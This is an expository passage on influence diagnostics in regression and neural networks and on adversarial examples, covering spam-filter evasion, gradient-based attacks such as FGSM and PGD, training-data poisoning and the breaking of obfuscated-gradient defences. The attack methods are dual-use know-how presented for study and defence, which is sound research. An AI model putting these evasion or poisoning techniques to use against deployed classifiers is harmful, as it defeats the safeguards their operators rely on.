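Here *p* is the number of coefficients, including the intercept, and *s*² is the estimated error variance, the sum of squared residuals divided by *n* − *p*. In the example, *s*² is 2.88/3 = 0.96. Deleting the last point changes the five fitted values by absolute amounts of 0.96, 0.24, 0.48, 1.20 and 5.52. The squares of these changes sum to 33.12, and dividing by 2 × 0.96 gives 17.25.

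A confidence region is a set of coefficient values around the estimate, and a 95% region is larger than a 50% one. Cook scaled *D* so that comparing it with the F-distribution shows which region's edge the estimate would reach after the deletion. For an uncomplicated analysis, Cook would like the estimate to stay well within something like a 10% region after every deletion. With two coefficients and five points, a distance of 17.25 corresponds to a region of about 98%. Changing the units of a feature doesn't affect *D*, though it does affect the distances between loan applicants.

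Another way of writing the same number separates its two sources:

*D*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ² / *p*) × *h*ᵢ / (1 − *h*ᵢ),

where *t*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / (*s*√(1 − *h*ᵢ)) is the studentised residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. The first factor shows how badly a point fits and the second how much the coefficients would respond to an unusual value there. Cook gives four hypothetical points with studentised residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.2 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In a regression with 27 cases and three coefficients, all four have a *D* of 3, and deleting any of them would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% region. Only the last two could be rejected as outliers in the response. For the first two, one would have to inspect the features.

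Studentising helps in the five-point example because the last point's studentised residual, −1.73, is the largest of the five in magnitude. With five points and two coefficients, a studentised residual can't exceed √3 (about 1.73) in magnitude, so the point has reached the maximum even though its value doesn't look alarming.

In other data, the case with the largest studentised residual is not the most influential. Cook analysed a regression of total employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest studentised residual and 1962 the highest leverage, but deleting 1951 moved the estimate furthest, to the edge of a 35% confidence region. Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. In a second dataset, with 13 observations, neither a large residual nor high leverage was enough by itself to make an observation influential. The observation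 with the highest leverage had a distance of only 0.02, and the one with the largest studentised residual had 0.08. Cook therefore recommends that regression programs print the studentised residual, leverage and distance for each observation.

Which case is most likely to be an outlier also depends on what we assume went wrong. If an error shifted one response up or down, the case with the largest studentised residual is the most likely outlier. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, credit Cook and Weisberg with proving in their 1982 book that this can change under other assumptions. If one response instead has a larger variance than the rest, the most likely outlier may not have the largest residual.

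### Hampel's influence curve

Deletion takes a case away completely. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, had instead studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, as a way to examine how robust it is to small changes in the data. Let *T* be an estimator, such as the mean, written as a function of the distribution *F* of the data. Give a small share ε of the total weight to a single value *z*, and shrink everything else to make room. The influence curve is the resulting change in the estimate per unit of ε:

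IC(*z*) = lim (ε → 0) [*T*((1 − ε)*F* + εδ_z) − *T*(*F*)] / ε,

where δ_z is the distribution with all its weight on *z*.

The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + ε*z*, so the influence curve of the mean is *z* − μ, which has no upper limit. Suppose nine people earn 40 and a tenth earns 140, for a mean of 50. The curve equals 90 at the tenth person's income. Deleting that person corresponds to ε = −1/9, so the formula predicts a change of −10, to a mean of 40. The prediction is exact because the mean is linear in ε. The median is 40 with or without the tenth person, and would still be 40 if that person earned ten times as much.

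For regression, give point *i* a weight *w*, leave every other weight at 1, and minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. At the minimum,

Σ_{j≠i} **x**ⱼ*e*ⱼ + *w* **x**ᵢ*e*ᵢ = 0.

A small change in *w* affects this equation directly and through the coefficients, on which all the residuals depend. Differentiating at *w* = 1 gives **x**ᵢ*e*ᵢ − **X**ᵀ**X** (d**β̂**/d*w*) = 0, and so

d**β̂**/d*w* = (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**ᵢ*e*ᵢ.

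Deleting the point takes *w* from 1 to 0. If the coefficients kept changing at this rate all the way, the total effect would be

**β̂** − **β̂**₍₋ᵢ₎ ≈ (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

which is the exact formula without the division by 1 − *h*ᵢ. Up to constants, (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and **x**ᵢ*e*ᵢ is the gradient of the point's loss with its sign reversed, and it was in this form that Koh and Liang applied the method to neural networks in 2017.

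### Why extrapolation fails at high leverage

At x = 10, the first-order estimate of the fitted value after deletion is 4.48 + 0.92 × 0.48 = 4.92, while the exact value is 10. The estimate always recovers a fraction 1 − *h*ᵢ of the true change, which is 80% at x = 4, where the leverage is 0.20, and 8% at x = 10, where the leverage is 0.92.

We can follow the fitted value at x = 10 as the last point loses weight, because it equals

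4 + 0.48 / (1 − 0.92(1 − *w*)).

At full weight this is 4.48. Halving the weight raises it only to 4.89, because no other point is near x = 10 and half the weight is still enough to keep the line low there. At a tenth of the weight it is 6.79, and more than half of the total change occurs as the weight falls from a tenth to zero. The derivative at full weight describes only the flat part of this curve, so it gives no information about the steep rise near zero weight.

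Measuring the rate of change with the point removed doesn't help. The fitted value then falls at a rate of 69 per unit of weight, so extrapolating to full weight gives −59, when the correct value is 4.48. In *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1982) compare several ways of turning Hampel's curve into a formula for a finite sample. For regression, the formulas differ mainly in how many times they divide by 1 − *h*ᵢ: not at all for the derivative at full weight, once for actual deletion, and twice for the derivative with the point removed.

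For most points in a large dataset, the choice hardly matters. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of coefficients, so with two coefficients and 1,000 cases the average leverage is 0.002. At that leverage, the first-order estimate is off by 0.2 per cent. The large errors occur at high-leverage points, which are among those an analyst most needs to find.

### Masking and group effects

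Adding a second point at x = 10, y = 4, identical to the last one, gives a slope of 0.25 for all six points and a fitted value of 4.25 at x = 10. Deleting either of the identical points brings back the original five-point line and its fitted value of 4.48, a change of only 0.23. Each now has a Cook's distance of 0.07, compared with 17.25 for the single point before, and the points at x = 1 and x = 4 rank higher, with 0.61 and 0.28. Deleting both changes the fitted value to 10. Statisticians call this masking, because each point hides the other's influence. When one is deleted, the other keeps the line almost unchanged.

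The two single deletions add up to a change of 0.46, while the joint deletion changes the fitted value by 5.75. The difference is an interaction like the one between size and location in the house-price model, but between training points instead of features. It comes from the denominator of the deletion formula. Each twin has a leverage of 0.479, so deleting one divides its residual by 1 − 0.479, or 0.521. Deleting both divides by 1 − 2 × 0.479, or about 0.042. First-order estimates can't show this interaction because they are linear in the weights, which makes the estimate for a group always the sum of its members' estimates, here 0.24.

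Points can also have large effects individually but none together. If the second point at x = 10 has a y of 16 instead of 4, the two points there lie equally far below and above the line y = x, and the fit to all six points is that line. Deleting the lower point raises the fitted value at x = 10 by 5.52, deleting the upper one lowers it by 5.52, and deleting both leaves the line unchanged.

Testing every group by deletion quickly becomes impractical, since 100 cases contain 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Another approach starts from a line that a few bad points can't move. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a single outlier can shift a least squares fit by any amount. They credit the statistician Peter Rousseeuw with removing this weakness by minimising the median of the squared errors instead of their mean. His fit can withstand contamination of up to half the data. With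 the twins at y = 4, this method chooses y = x, which fits four of the six points perfectly and leaves both twins with residuals of −6.

Larger models have the same problem with groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite several papers in which related training examples had a much larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. They credit Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2019) with showing that the sum is generally a lower bound on the influence of such a group, as it is for the twins. Koh and colleagues also compared first-order estimates with the actual effects of removing groups from real datasets. The estimates correlated well with the actual effects even when they were far off in size, although the paper's theoretical analysis shows that this need not hold in general. Summed scores can therefore help to choose which groups to leave out when retraining, but they are a poor measure of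 how much the model will change.

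## Adversarial examples: discovery, attacks and defences since 2013

Small effects can also add up within a single input that someone else chooses after training. Spammers exploited this years before the term "adversarial example" appeared in 2013.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

A naive Bayes spam filter gives each word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. This is a linear rule like the one for loans, so anyone who knows the weights can work out how to get a message through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Each change to a message reduces the spammer's payoff, for example by making the message less effective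 at selling the product. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest reduction, and leaves the message alone if even that reduction outweighs the benefit of getting through. Finding this set exactly is NP-hard, but once the weights have been rounded to whole numbers, a computer can find it by considering one word at a time.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call it unrealistic to assume, as this game does, that the spammer knows every weight. Their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, from the same year, tests attacks by spammers who know less. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (also a weighted sum of words, but with weights chosen directly to separate spam from legitimate mail) on about half a million Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam,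 probably because many spam messages already contained random words. Adding words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better. With the best source of ordinary English for each filter, an estimated 112 added words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 got half past the maximum entropy filter.

A spammer who can send test messages needs only 30 words for either filter. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it word by word into a spam message, stopping as soon as the filter blocks it. Because the filter only just blocks this message, adding dictionary words to it one at a time reveals which words have negative weights.

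The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate, but it was no harder to fool. Its most negative weight was almost five times as large as that of naive Bayes, and adding the one word with that weight lowered a typical blocked message's spam score by 63% of the amount needed to get through.

Word lists suit linear filters, where a word has the same effect in every message. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked support vector machines and neural networks, which can have curved decision boundaries. Their attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, and it easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) notes that if the score is not convex, this search can end at a local minimum in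 a region with no real samples. These attacks do not change the training data. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues also demonstrate poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data to mislead the learning algorithm.

### The closest image with another label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image *x* that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

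minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

Here *f* returns the network's label, and ‖*r*‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. Since this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised *c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) and adjusted *c* to find a small change that produced the label *l*. This finds a close image with the wrong label, though not necessarily the closest one.

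The attack succeeded on every image and every network tested. AlexNet, a network for recognising photographs, labelled altered pictures "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, typical changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the same kind of network still classified 51% of them correctly.

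More surprisingly, images altered to fool one network also fooled others, even though one would expect a network's weak points to depend on its random starting parameters and its training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same layer sizes, while B's were different. For each network, they then altered test images until it misclassified all of them. The table gives the error rates after they enlarged these changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel.

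| Altered images made for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| No network (random noise of the same size) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Before they were enlarged, the changes fooled networks trained on the other half of the data only 5 to 8% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for noise. The changes therefore transfer only partially, and they transfer better between networks that share training data. Even so, someone without access to a model's parameters can attack it by training a substitute and using images altered to fool the substitute.

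### Many small changes and one large effect

The loan rule has only two features, so small changes cannot add up to much. If income and debt each change by ten dollars, the score moves by at most 0.003. An image has thousands of features, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that having that many features is enough to make even a linear model vulnerable.

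Suppose an attacker can change each input to a linear model by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. This raises it by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average absolute weight. With 10,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01 when all weights are equal in size.

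For a neural network, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method computes it once and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where θ stands for the parameters, *y* is the correct label, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each input. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst change within the limit. For a network it is an approximation, but it takes far less computation than the search by Szegedy and colleagues.

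On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost entirely black and white. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, a network's error rate was 87.15% with ε = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed a photograph classifier's answer with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

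The error rate doesn't always rise much with ε. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of around 63 to 69% as ε ranges from 2 to 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a single long step can miss the worst direction.

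Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because different models learn similar weights for the same task. When their neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered image, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The view that networks behave almost linearly remains disputed, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the step from an original image to its altered version crosses many of a network's linear pieces instead of staying within one.

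### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack as a defence, called adversarial training. Throughout training, they generated altered images using the network's current parameters and trained the network to label them correctly. This reduced the network's error rate on altered MNIST images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

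The 17.9% refers to the same one-step attack that produced the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead start from the worst case within a set *S* of allowed changes:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of finding parameters that keep this largest loss small. If the largest loss is close to zero for every image, no allowed change can fool the network on any of them.

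For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within the limit, takes a small step in the direction of the sign of the gradient, and resets any pixel that has passed the limit to the limit. It then repeats this with a new gradient. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the limit is 8, its brightness must stay between 92 and 108. A step of 2 from 107 would reach 109, so the method resets it to 108. Training uses the resulting images instead of the originals and updates the parameters with an ordinary gradient step. With the seven steps used for CIFAR-10, each parameter update requires seven additional gradient computations.

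| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy on MNIST (limit 0.3 of the range) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (limit 8 out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient descent on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The fast gradient sign method alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network of the same design to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images, where ordinary training reached 95.2%. It also required large networks. Very small networks trained against projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, gave the same answer for every image. When the allowed changes to an image were large, training against the fast gradient sign method did not help, because the networks adapted to that attack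 and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

The inner problem has many local maxima, so a search could stop far below the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from each dataset. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but concede that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. The results also hold only for the chosen set of changes. On MNIST, accuracy drops sharply just beyond the limit used in training.

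### From pixels to printed stickers

All these image attacks set pixel values directly, but an attacker may only be able to change the object in front of the camera. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) cites a method by Brown and colleagues for printing stickers that fool a classifier. A sticker can change a small region completely, so a defence that assumes tiny changes to every pixel doesn't cover this attack.

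A printed pattern also has to work from different angles and distances and in different light. One technique for this, expectation over transformation, optimises the classifier's average output over many random transformations of the image. The same averaging later defeated several defences that relied on randomness.

### Defences that hid the gradient

By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with repeated gradient steps, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them left adversarial examples in place but made the gradient useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and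 one partially, within the limits the original papers had set.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that hides the gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed predictions, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients. These gradients are slightly wrong, but following them for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

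Other defences resized images at random or switched off random neurons. This made the gradient vary between runs, so the attack averaged it over many runs. PixelDefend uses a model of what normal images look like to "clean" each image before classification. The PixelDefend paper described gradients through the cleaning step as too difficult to compute, but the attack approximated them.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
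|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images before classification | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The table leaves out four of the nine defences, including Defense-GAN, the one that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, which they attribute to imperfections in how it works in practice. In theory, the idea offers no protection. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not disprove their claims. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone because it had trained against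 a weak attack.

The original tests sometimes contained warning signs. For the combined thermometer defence, images altered for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access left it at 80%. More access should never make an attack weaker, so the attack with full access must have been missing examples. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs:

- a single step works better than repeated steps;
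- unlimited changes do not fool the network every time;
- random guessing finds examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger limit does not increase success.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had said the same when they proposed the list.

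### What an unsuccessful search proves

A single adversarial example proves that a model is vulnerable. An attack that finds no example doesn't show whether none exists within the limit or the attack missed it. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack breaks a defence, so defending it means showing that no attack can succeed. An exact search would determine whether an example exists, but for neural networks it is limited by the NP-completeness result of Barceló and colleagues.

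Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and it can be far too high. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tested only the fast gradient sign method and reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with changes above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can do better than guess.

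Better testing lowers this upper limit. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 0%. They also recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. If the defence later changes, a new attack is needed.

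### Guarantees and their cost

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size alters the answer. Szegedy and colleagues had already described one way to obtain such a proof. Their method calculates the largest factor by which each layer of a network can magnify a change, then multiplies these factors to get a limit for the whole network. If the product is small, no adversarial examples can exist close to the original input. For AlexNet, however, the factors of the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A limit that large guarantees almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable either.

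Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, cites a 2019 paper on it by Cohen and colleagues as an example of provable guarantees. The method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one class wins with a probability *p* above one half, no change shorter than

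*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. The length is straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.9, this number is 1.28. The worst case is a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, it must be 1.28σ away from the image, and after any shorter move most copies still fall on that side.

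We don't know *p* exactly, so we have to estimate it by running the network on a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If we want 99.9% confidence and every copy gets the same answer, we can guarantee a distance of about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. Each prediction then takes 100,000 runs of the network instead of one. More noise increases the guaranteed distance but makes the images harder to classify.

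A guarantee measured in straight-line distance also translates poorly into a limit on each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee extends only to a distance of 0.95, even when all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. It therefore doesn't cover the full range of changes against which Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy.

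### Robust accuracy since 2017

Most comparisons of defences still rely on attacks. *RobustBench* describes a ranking of more than 120 models, all tested with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, some with full access to the model and some without. In an earlier large study, AutoAttack was more reliable than the original tests for almost every defence. Since developers could tune a defence to this combination, the organisers also invite adaptive attacks and record the lowest accuracy any attack has produced for each model.

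Nicholas Carlini, who took part in the 2018 re-test, has a copy of the ranking on his website, on a page titled *Initial Query*. The copy appears to date from 2024. The top model, published in 2023, had a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8 out of 255, and it classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly. For the same dataset and limit, Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% and 87.3% in 2017. The newer model used a much larger network and was trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. AutoAttack still fooled it on nearly a quarter of the images that it otherwise classified correctly.

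CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and belong to only ten classes, so this progress may not carry over to harder tasks. It also does not protect networks without special training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that most networks of this type, which is standard for images, are vulnerable to small adversarial changes in their input. Adversarial inputs also exist for language models, including those that accept images.

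## Influence functions for neural networks, 2017 to 2022

In linear regression, one matrix inverse is enough to calculate the effect of deleting any training example. A neural network can have millions of parameters, which makes the inverse impractical to compute. The theory also requires the loss to be at a minimum, but training often stops before then. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to neural networks despite these problems. Later researchers disagreed about what the scores measure, and some proposed other ways to trace a prediction to its training data.

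### From a training example to a test loss

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over *n* training examples. Giving an example *z* a little extra weight ε moves this minimum at the rate

dθ̂/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where *H* is the Hessian of the average loss and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. This is the classical regression result, extended to other losses. Multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of *z* on that loss:

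*I*(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* changes the test loss by about −*I*/*n*. If the loss rises, *z* was helpful for this prediction, and if it falls, *z* was harmful.

The formula approximates the test loss by a straight line, which works only for small changes. In the earlier example, nine people earn 40 and one earns 140, so a model that predicts the mean for everyone predicts 50. If the loss is half the squared error, *H* = 1. For a test person who earns 45, the gradient is 5 and the loss is 12.5. The high earner's gradient is −90, which gives an influence of 450. The formula therefore predicts that removing the high earner changes the test loss by −45, to an impossible negative value. Removing the high earner actually lowers the prediction to 40, which is just as far from 45, so the loss stays the same.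 With tens of thousands of training examples, one removal usually moves the parameters much less, and the approximation improves.

The formula gives more influence to training examples that the model fits badly, because their gradients are larger. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain each change to the parameters. Koh and Liang show why this matters using logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. If the inverse Hessian is left out, every training image of a 7 counts as helpful for recognising a test 7, because pixel values are never negative, but many of those images turn out to be harmful when it is included.

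### Avoiding the inverse

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix by using Hessian-vector products. The product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*, and for a single training example it takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They use repeated products to approximate *s* = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*_test). Scoring a training example then requires only its gradient and the dot product of that gradient with *s*.

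One way to find *H*⁻¹*v* is to minimise ½*t*ᵀ*Ht* − *v*ᵀ*t* over vectors *t*. The gradient of this expression is *Ht* − *v*, which is zero exactly when *t* = *H*⁻¹*v*. The conjugate gradient method searches for this minimum and multiplies *H* by one vector per step. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but a good approximation usually takes fewer.

Each of these steps goes through the whole training set. A faster method, stochastic estimation, uses the series

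*H*⁻¹*v* = *v* + (*I* − *H*)*v* + (*I* − *H*)²*v* + …,

where *I* is here the identity matrix. The series converges if the curvature is positive in every direction and the loss has been scaled to keep it at or below 1. The method starts with *v* as its estimate and repeatedly replaces the estimate with *v* plus (*I* − *H*) times the estimate. With one parameter, *v* = 1 and *H* = 0.5, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. At each step, the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example can stand in for *H*. On 55,000 MNIST digits, averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results without using every image. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

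Both methods require positive curvature, but a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang therefore use damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. This mostly affects directions in which the loss is nearly flat. With λ = 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 10 hardly changes, while the inverse of a curvature of 0.001 drops from 1,000 to about 91.

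### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on all ten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then removed that image's 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining the model after each removal. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

A harder test in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training images. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12, but the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. Koh and Liang measured the actual change for each image by continuing training from the fitted parameters for 30,000 steps without the image, so the 0.86 doesn't show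 how well the estimates match retraining from scratch.

Koh and Liang also tested a linear support vector machine, whose loss is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the rest. A straight line has no curvature, so the Hessian does not reflect how close an example is to the bend where the loss starts to rise, and the estimates were inaccurate. They then replaced the bend with a smooth curve in the influence formula only. The new estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects of retraining the original model.

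### Two models that are right for different reasons

Influence scores can reveal differences between models that agree on a prediction. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, a large image network, with only its last layer trained. The other was a support vector machine that compares images by their pixels. Both correctly classified a test image of a fish.

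For the support vector machine, influence declined with pixel distance, to almost none for training images that looked very different from the test image. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and the two most helpful training images suggested that the network had recognised the distinctive features of clownfish. Its fifth most helpful image was a dog. The comparison used a single test image, and the clownfish explanation is based on looking at the images rather than on a further test.

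Koh and Liang also used influence to attack the network through its training data. They calculated how changing the pixels of a training image would affect the loss on a chosen test image, moved each pixel a small step in the direction that increased that loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. Of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, they flipped the predictions for 335 (57%) by altering a single training image out of 1,800. Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

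Retraining confirmed these flips, so the attack is also evidence that the scores correctly predict the direction of an effect, at least when only the last layer is trained. Its practical danger is harder to judge. Koh and Liang used a separate altered training set for each test image, and they expect the attack to become harder with more training examples. They also kept the changes so small that the images had the same 8-bit representation as before, so saving them as ordinary 8-bit files would undo the attack.

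### Small changes to the test image

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the training data or the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, trained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 images of roses and sunflowers. They then altered 200 test images to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images, using a single step much like the fast gradient sign method.

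With changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average, although the predicted label stayed the same. The influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the most influential images for a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Random changes of about 10 levels had a smaller effect, lowering the rank correlation between the two sets of scores to 0.8. (A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists and is 1 when the order is the same.)

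Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the method wrong. The scores can be correct for both images, because the network itself responds differently to them. A list of influential examples may therefore apply only to the exact input it was computed for.

### Tests on deeper networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined whether the scores are correct. They began with a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute the network's Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared influence estimates with retraining for the most influential training flowers, about a sixth of the total.

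The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Using the exact Hessian rules out errors from stochastic estimation, so the approximation itself must have become worse.

Basu and colleagues then tested larger image networks, starting with a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's. The table shows rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. Each value comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images.

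| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

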